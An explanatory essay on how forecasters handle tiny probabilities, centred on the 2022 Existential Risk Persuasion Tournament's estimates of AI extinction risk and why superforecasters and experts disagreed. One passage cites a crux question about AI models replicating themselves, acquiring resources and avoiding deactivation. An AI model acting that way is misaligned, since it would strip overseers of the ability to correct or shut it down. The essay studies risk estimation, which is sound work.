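# Leaving Probability for Surprises: Extreme Forecasts and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

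## Why do careful forecasters avoid 0% and 100%, and how much should they leave for surprises?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls by June. One forecast is hard to grade on its own, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but many can be graded together. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they put at 10% happen about 10% of the time, the events they put at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and so on. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day will be calibrated, but their forecasts will be of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasters also move away from the average when the evidence lets them.

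Much of what researchers know about this skill comes from forecasting tournaments. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to forecast the answers to hundreds of geopolitical questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Each year it took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them to work in teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, whereas if they had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. However, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) notes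 that the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

People now ask the same forecasters about much less likely events. In 2022, at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Both figures describe a tail risk, a harmful outcome with a low probability and very large consequences, and both are outside the range of probabilities in which superforecasters showed their accuracy. At such low probabilities, a forecaster's habit of never saying 0% can account for a large part of the estimate.

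### Cromwell's rule

In Kokotajlo's summary, Tetlock's description of the typical superforecaster begins with "cautious", explained as "Nothing is certain". Metaculus, a public forecasting website, only accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. A tail allowance is the probability a forecaster deliberately keeps on outcomes that their main line of reasoning rules out.

Statisticians call the principle of avoiding 0% and 100% Cromwell's rule. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's reason is that under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The rule multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor for how well the hypothesis fits the new evidence, then rescales, and zero times any factor is zero. Even a tiny probability,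 however, can become large. If a hypothesis starts at odds of one to a million, and three independent pieces of evidence are each a thousand times likelier if it is true, the odds rise to a thousand to one in favour.

Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with log odds. On that scale 0% and 100% are infinitely far away, so no finite amount of evidence can move a forecaster to either one from a probability in between. Lindley allowed one exception, for logic. Once an accurate calculation has established the millionth digit of pi, for example, a forecaster may assign zero probability to the other nine digits.

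Cromwell's rule gives almost no guidance on how much probability to leave for surprises. A forecaster who answers one in a billion follows it as fully as one who answers 1%. Choosing between those answers requires knowing how harmful mistakes would be and how often reasoning fails.

### The price of a surprise

Tournaments grade forecasters with proper scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Two common ones are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score, which IARPA used, is 2(1 − f)² for a yes-or-no question, where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The log score is ln(f), which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Kokotajlo calculates that a calibrated forecaster who is always 80% confident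 would average a Brier score of 0.32, roughly the middle of the IARPA field, while one who is always 93% confident would average about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

Now suppose that an event happens which the forecaster thought very unlikely.

| Probability given to the event | Brier score, 2(1 − f)² | Log score, ln(f) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1.960 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | −6.91 |
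| 0% | 2 | minus infinity |

If an event happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 0% differ by only 0.04. Under the log score, however, no later success can offset a single wrong 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns users that going from 99% to 99.9% raises their score by only about 0.009 if the forecast is right, but lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong.

Brier and log scoring also differ in how they treat errors of the same size in opposite directions. One forecaster says 1% when the true chance is 0.1%, and another says 0.1% when the true chance is 1%. The expected Brier loss, relative to stating the true chance, is 2(0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00016, for both. The expected log loss, measured the same way, is about 0.007 for the overestimate and 0.014 for the underestimate. The Brier loss is around a thousandth of a very good forecaster's average score, so a tournament that uses Brier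 scoring gives people almost no reason to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance. It also takes a great many resolved questions for anyone to notice the mistake.

Doubt about a small probability tends to raise the best forecast. If a forecaster thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure, the best report under either rule is their average, 0.55%, which is more than five times the lower figure and a little over half the higher one.

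### When the reasoning itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that tendency into a general argument. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster X has calculated it on the supposition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument may contain a slip in the arithmetic, a model that leaves out something important, or a mistaken background theory. The full probability is therefore

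P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the probability is 2%. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.95 × 0.0001, or 0.000095, to the overall probability. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the model's own figure. More than nine tenths of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the same model until its figure fell to 1 in 100,000 would only lower the total to about 0.10%.

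The least reliable part of this estimate is the 2%, the risk if the argument fails. Changing it to 0.2% lowers the total to about 0.02%, while changing it to 20% raises the total above 1%. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate, and it is probably what people disagree about in most disputes over rare disasters.

There is at least some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and retractions catch only serious, visible errors. Calculations can also be wrong when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

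Their most telling case is the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It used about 30 steps of reasoning to conclude that the chance of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was at most 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times that bound. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis was flawed because it overrated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to record the opposite result. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | flawed) may be very small.

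Some probability estimates are too low to take at face value, because no human argument is reliable enough to support them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford about the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Allowing for a possible flaw in a risk estimate tends to raise a tiny estimate, because almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. For middling probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower, but the correction there is negligible anyway (10% might become 10.001%). They also apply the argument to their own paper. In their main example, their method raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If the method has only a 10% chance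 of being right, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Tiny probabilities can still be reliable. People who run lotteries, for example, correctly calculate chances below one in a million. When the odds are less clear, forecasters can support a tiny probability with a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, because both arguments would then have to fail together.

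### Why winning forecasters go to extremes anyway

Forecasters can also hold back too much. Mellers and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's wide winning margins to how quickly it found ways to push probabilities towards 0 for things that did not happen and towards 1 for things that did. In *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, warns against lingering near "maybe" as well as against rushing to judgment, and counts both false alarms and misses as errors.

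The project also "extremized" its group forecasts, pushing them towards 0% or 100%. It took the geometric mean of its forecasters' odds and raised it to a power estimated from data. If the power were 2, a group average of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would become 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). The full method, which also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to better forecasters, beat a simple average by as much as 60%.

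A group's forecast can need to be further from 50% than its members' forecasts, because the members may have different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the right answer for the pair. If they saw different flips, the right answer for the pair is 4/5, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3. So even when every member is calibrated, the average of their forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, which makes it too high for unlikely events.

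Warren Hatch, a superforecaster who runs Good Judgment, told Thoman in *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting* that experts generally overestimate the probability of events in their own field. Hatch has a commercial interest in saying so, because he sells an alternative to expert forecasts, but his claim fits the tournament results. It also matters for the XPT, where experts gave the higher forecast.

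Making forecasts bolder and leaving room for surprises mostly affect different parts of the probability scale. If an event doesn't happen, having lowered its forecast from 30% to 5% improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.005, while going from 1% to 0% improves it by only 0.0002. The Good Judgment Project could have kept nearly all of its gains from bolder forecasts while leaving one percentage point for surprises.

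Extremizing conflicts with leaving room for surprises when the forecast is already small. Raising the odds to a power of 2 turns 10% into 1.2%, but it also turns 1% into about 1 in 9,800, which removes an allowance that every member of the group may have left on purpose. Extremizing is justified when people hold separate pieces of evidence, but pooling their forecasts doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that they all share. The project estimated its power on questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, so its success is weak support for extremizing a 1% risk of disaster.

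Hatch's account of the pandemic illustrates this combination. Some forecasters had already assigned a low probability to a pandemic, as one of what Hatch calls "dark gray swans". When Covid-19 began to spread, many experts relied on models built from calmer times and expected containment, while Hatch's forecasters, by Hatch's account, reacted sooner. Hatch advises relying less on the old models at such moments. In the formula above, this means raising P(flawed) when the world stops resembling the data.

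### Why no fixed allowance works

No standard figure, say 1%, suits everything that seems impossible, partly because the right figure depends on how long a period the forecast covers. If a disaster has a steady 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or about 54%. At that steady rate, a forecaster who gives the disaster a 1% chance next year has unintentionally forecast that it is more likely than not by the end of the century. A 1% chance over the whole period corresponds to about 0.013% a year, or 1 in 7,800.

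Giving every unlikely outcome 1% also causes problems when many outcomes are mutually exclusive. In an election with forty hopeless candidates, giving each 1% leaves only 60% for those with a real chance, and a hundred hopeless candidates would leave nothing. Probabilities for separate questions do not have to sum to 100%, but a forecaster who gives 1% to each of 500 unlikely events should still expect about five of them to happen. If none does, 1% was probably too high.

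A fixed floor also loses information. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 10%. Replacing every figure below 1% with 1% is also rounding, and it erases the difference between a 1 in 200 risk and a 1 in 20,000 risk.

Developers of AI forecasters now write the rule against 0% and 100% into their systems' instructions, and they face the same problem of how much to leave for surprises. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the news and forecast events. They instruct it not to give a probability of 0 or 1 unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain, but they also warn it that "reflexive hedging" will lose points. In BLF, a rival agent they ran for comparison, the program automatically raises any yes-or-no forecast below 5% to 5% and lowers any above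 95% to 95%. It doesn't adjust multiple-choice forecasts, where a minimum of 5% on each of twenty-one options would add up to more than 100%. A 5% floor does little harm on a question about next month's news, but on the XPT's question about extinction from AI, it would force an answer of at least 5%, which is higher than either group's figure.

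## What did the 2022 tournament find, and why did the two groups disagree?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose members include Philip Tetlock, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including AI researchers, people with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. Over four stages, participants worked alone, then in online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed groups. The tournament had 59 questions, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on it.

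FRI could reward accuracy on questions that resolved early, but not on those about outcomes as late as 2100. For questions beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted best earned the highest scores. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued for such measures because feedback about existential risk comes slowly. The method relies on forecasters expecting one another to aim at the truth, so that a forecaster's honest estimate is also a good prediction of everyone else's. In a randomized experiment, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by Brier scoring. FRI also paid bonuses for written rationales that persuaded other people.

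In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI either killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. "Experts" means all the domain experts in the first two rows and only the AI experts in the last two.

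| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

### How far apart were they?

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. Superforecasters therefore did leave some probability for it, and the dispute is over how much to leave. We can't tell from the median how much of that 0.38% came from a specific path to disaster and how much forecasters set aside for surprises. Even with this low forecast, superforecasters thought the risk deserved funding. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

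At least two of the experts put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, well under the experts' median. Rosenberg and colleagues later recruited them as sceptics for the follow-up study.

Many participants argued that killing everyone is extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt such people down. This is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the gap between the groups. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a crude estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.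 The groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

Timing explains some of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts, of whom only about 20 answered. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, a ratio of just over two. The survey defined extinction slightly differently from the tournament, so these comparisons are rough.

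### Why didn't months of debate bring them together?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and feel freer to do so when the answer is too far off to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

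That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating how many others share one's worry is some evidence of poor judgment, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. Confirmation bias could keep a superforecaster near 0.38% as easily as an expert near 3%.

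Some readers of the results suspected that the participants had not understood each other. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. They matched them with 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Both groups then estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year.

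The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well. The concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

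Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). This is probably right for these 22 people. But FRI had picked them because they disagreed strongly and could defend their positions, so they may have been harder to persuade than typical XPT participants.

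### What would settle it?

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The median sceptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

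Rosenberg and colleagues describe two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, initially put the risk at 0.20%, and would move to 0.22% if METR found these abilities and 0.196% if it didn't. Yael began at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%, respectively. A positive finding would widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Since both thought a negative finding more likely, they could expect the gap to shrink, but only by about one percentage point.

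The sceptics had a mathematical reason to expect to learn so little. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would pull the average above 0.1%. So someone with a very low forecast must think a large increase unlikely, but they can still make one if something they didn't expect happens. If METR did find those abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%.

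For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate of the risk would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, said they had halved their own estimates. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5% by 2030. It is reasonable to defer to people whose judgment one trusts, but this leaves little common ground when the two sides trust different people.

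The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely (90% for sceptics, 88% for the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause one of a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. The concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100 and the sceptics 7.6%, though one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

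*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined what prominent optimists and pessimists about AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concluded that they differ mainly in their forecasts and their models of cause and effect, and much less in their moral views. People may not give their real reasons on a podcast, but the sceptical and concerned participants in FRI's study disagreed in much the same way.

### Did superforecasters rely too much on the past, or know too little about AI?

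Superforecasters usually start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group also appealed to precedent, noting that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Forecasters can't determine from the historical record which comparison to use, and that choice matters more than any later adjustment.

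The sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. In such arguments, small differences over the chance of each step compound quickly. Suppose extinction requires five steps. If each has a one in three chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 0.4%, but if each has a one in two chance, it is about 3%. Two people could therefore be as far apart as the XPT's superforecasters and experts without disagreeing sharply about any single step.

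Critics of the XPT offered a simpler explanation. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped to people who thought its recent advances were mostly hype. He also didn't notice anyone on the expert side with substantial expertise in machine learning.

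A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may choose to learn about it. The 2023 study is better evidence because it gave sceptics the relevant reading and let them question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the arguments therefore probably doesn't explain these sceptics' views, but the superforecasters with the weakest rationales, whom FRI did not invite, might have moved further.

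In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their forecasts were nearly the same. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that experts put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI extinction is 7.9. Superforecasters had spent years on geopolitical questions, so unfamiliarity with the field is a much less natural explanation for the nuclear gap. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from different general views of how fragile the world is.

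### Were the experts selected for concern?

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study the question and to volunteer for a tournament about it. FRI's *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited applications on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where existential risk is a popular subject. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% compared with 19%). If the less worried experts were the ones who left, the median forecast of those who stayed would be too high, but the dropout rate alone doesn't show who left.

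The XPT's 3% is therefore weak evidence about what AI experts in general believe. Selection doesn't necessarily make the figure wrong, because some people presumably joined the field after finding the arguments convincing. The experts also didn't simply repeat the usual numbers from effective altruism. They put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%. That was more than five times the 0.1% that Toby Ord, a philosopher influential in the movement, had given for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, a broader category, over a similar period.

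### Did the rewards or the format distort the answers?

Participants who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. But this may not mean that better forecasters were less worried. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions without knowing more about AI.

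A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it gives no extra reward to a participant with an unusual but correct view of 2100. But rewarding people for guessing the consensus should, if anything, have drawn the two groups together, so it is a poor explanation for the eightfold gap between them.

The way FRI asked the question could matter more. In a separate FRI survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. An FRI employee expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, but FRI didn't test this in the XPT. The XPT's background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, and participants may have stayed near those estimates.

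Evaluators for the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, asked for more statistical measures and inference in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) working paper. According to an AI-written comparison that the Unjournal posted under FRI's announcement, the journal version does not include the changes they asked for in several of their major suggestions, including this one.

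Participants described uneven effort. Damien Laird, in a post-mortem that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, recalled that comments and messages tailed off during the tournament. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback and never got to know a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Others remembered answers that made no sense, such as giving an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. A few careless answers usually don't change a median much. Careless debate can't explain why the groups started so far apart, but it may help explain why they stayed apart, although the 2023 participants, who had moderators and regular calls, hardly moved either.

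## Can a track record show who is right about very small probabilities?

The main reason to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% is their record, which they earned on questions where the answer was in real doubt. Relying on it here assumes that people who can tell 30% from 60% can also tell 0.3% from 3%. Some critics of this assumption object that forecasters can ignore disasters in tournaments, while others object that forecasters who exaggerate disasters are never caught.

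### Probabilities and the size of losses

The best-known critic of the first kind is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), he describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up, while holding a bet that it will go down. The forecast and the bet are consistent. If the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%, it will probably rise, but betting on a fall makes money on average. A yes-or-no forecast of whether the market will fall leaves out how far it could fall.

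How much this matters depends on the kind of loss. With thin-tailed quantities such as human height, anything that passes a very high threshold probably passes it by only a little. Many kinds of damage instead follow a power law, under which the chance of a loss greater than x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). The number α is called the tail index, and a lower α means more extreme events. Given that a loss has passed a threshold K, the chance that it also passes some larger x is (K/x)^α. Adding this up over all x above K gives an average loss of

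K + K/(α − 1) = αK/(α − 1), for α greater than 1.

At α = 1.5 the average is 3K, and at α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses, it is about 7.7K. With α = 1.15, someone who multiplies the probability of a flood that does at least a billion dollars of damage by a billion dollars would understate the expected damage by a factor of nearly eight. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors used this argument against superforecasting, calling it a "masquerade" that presents sports-like tournaments as a way to assess tail risks. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a machine-learning paper, makes a similar complaint about scoring. It argues that where extreme events are important, the total size of a forecaster's errors matters more than how often they are right, and that current metrics do too little to penalise people who ignore tail risks.

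Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to measure tail risks. The organisers left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, because virtually everyone would get them right. Tetlock and colleagues would have forecasters get better at telling real threats from false alarms, and let policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustration, when forecasters catch half of the real threats, the false-alarm rate is 16% for superforecasters and 31% for ordinary forecasters.

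They also admitted that there are sound statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle tail risks. Their best argument is that people who reject probabilities in favour of precaution still have to judge which frightening stories are probable enough to deserve a response, even if they never write the probabilities down. Otherwise, anyone with a vivid enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

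Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the chance of passing a threshold and the expected loss beyond it can move in opposite directions. When a distribution becomes more skewed, fewer events pass the threshold, but those that do are larger. They added that a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in the size of the loss. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the loss exceeded with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α), so at α = 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the loss. Taleb and colleagues put α for pandemics and wars well below 1.

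They also asked whether changing the estimate of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Each side chose an example that suited its case, but the tenfold change in the pandemic example is closer to the dispute about AI, where the two groups' forecasts differ eightfold.

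Tetlock and Taleb had tried to work this out in a joint paper in 2013, but they never finished it. Tetlock blamed the failure partly on Taleb's proposed alternative, which was to make institutions robust against extreme events instead of estimating their probability. Tetlock objected that this is very expensive, so someone still has to set priorities, which requires probabilities. They no longer agree on what the draft said. Tetlock cites it as recognising that the two approaches complement each other, and Taleb says it claimed the exact opposite.

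### Does the objection apply to extinction?

Events like extinction are an exception under Taleb's own mathematics. If the loss is the same everywhere beyond a threshold, multiplying that loss by the probability of passing the threshold gives the exact expected loss beyond it. Extinction meets this condition because no disaster can kill more than everyone. People disagree about how bad extinction would be, especially about whether to count future generations, but that affects the size of the loss and does not change an eightfold difference between two people's probabilities.

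The objection has more force against the XPT's questions about catastrophe, which counted the death of 10% of humanity and the death of 90% as the same event, but even there the loss has a limit. Taleb argues that the ceiling on death tolls is so remote that analysts can treat them as unlimited. This is reasonable for a threshold of a thousand deaths, but a toll that starts at a tenth of humanity can only grow tenfold. If α is 1.15 and deaths are capped at the whole population, the average toll beyond the threshold is about 2.9 times the threshold instead of 7.7 times.

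Forecasters can also give more than one number. In 2022, Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov proposed asking them for the death tolls that match a series of probabilities, such as 25%, 1% and 0.1%, which would trace out the distribution that Taleb wants. For AI extinction, the more serious problem is that skill at estimating probabilities may fade when the probabilities are tiny, as Tetlock and colleagues conceded.

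### Would anyone notice an exaggerated risk?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a personal record of accuracy. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic. For AI extinction, there are no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so the forecaster's record is the only justification left.

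Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help either, because no scoring rule adequately penalizes overestimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probability, and so does G, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

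So many forecasts are needed because G's floor affects only 1% of the questions, and makes little difference even there, while luck on all the other questions moves both scores up and down. The number needed grows with the variance of each forecaster's score divided by the square of the average gap between the forecasters. With a floor of ε, the gap is on the order of ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score, while the variance is about 0.1 per question.

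Tournaments, however, usually ask everyone the same questions. We can redo the calculation on that basis, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't do. F and G then get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so their luck on those questions cancels out. For an event whose true probability p is below ε:

- if it doesn't happen, F's log score beats G's by about ε − p;
- if it does happen, F's log score falls behind by ln(ε/p).

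Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the difference is also about ε²/4. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, the expected total lead has to be 1.645 times its standard deviation, so the number of questions needed is

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε².

With a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000. The formula assumes that F's total lead follows a bell curve, but a few large losses dominate that total, and allowing for them raises the answer to about 140,000. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 100,000. Asking both forecasters the same questions makes the task roughly a thousand times easier under the log score and ten million times easier under the Brier score.

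Only about 1,400 of those 140,000 questions would have true probabilities below 1%, and about seven of those events would happen. The other questions add nothing to the comparison, so about 1,400 questions could be enough to tell F from G if they were all about events this unlikely. The IARPA tournaments included a little over 400 questions in four years, chosen to avoid such events. A tournament with 1,400 would be a big project, but possible. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, though, and their other errors would make G's habit harder to spot.

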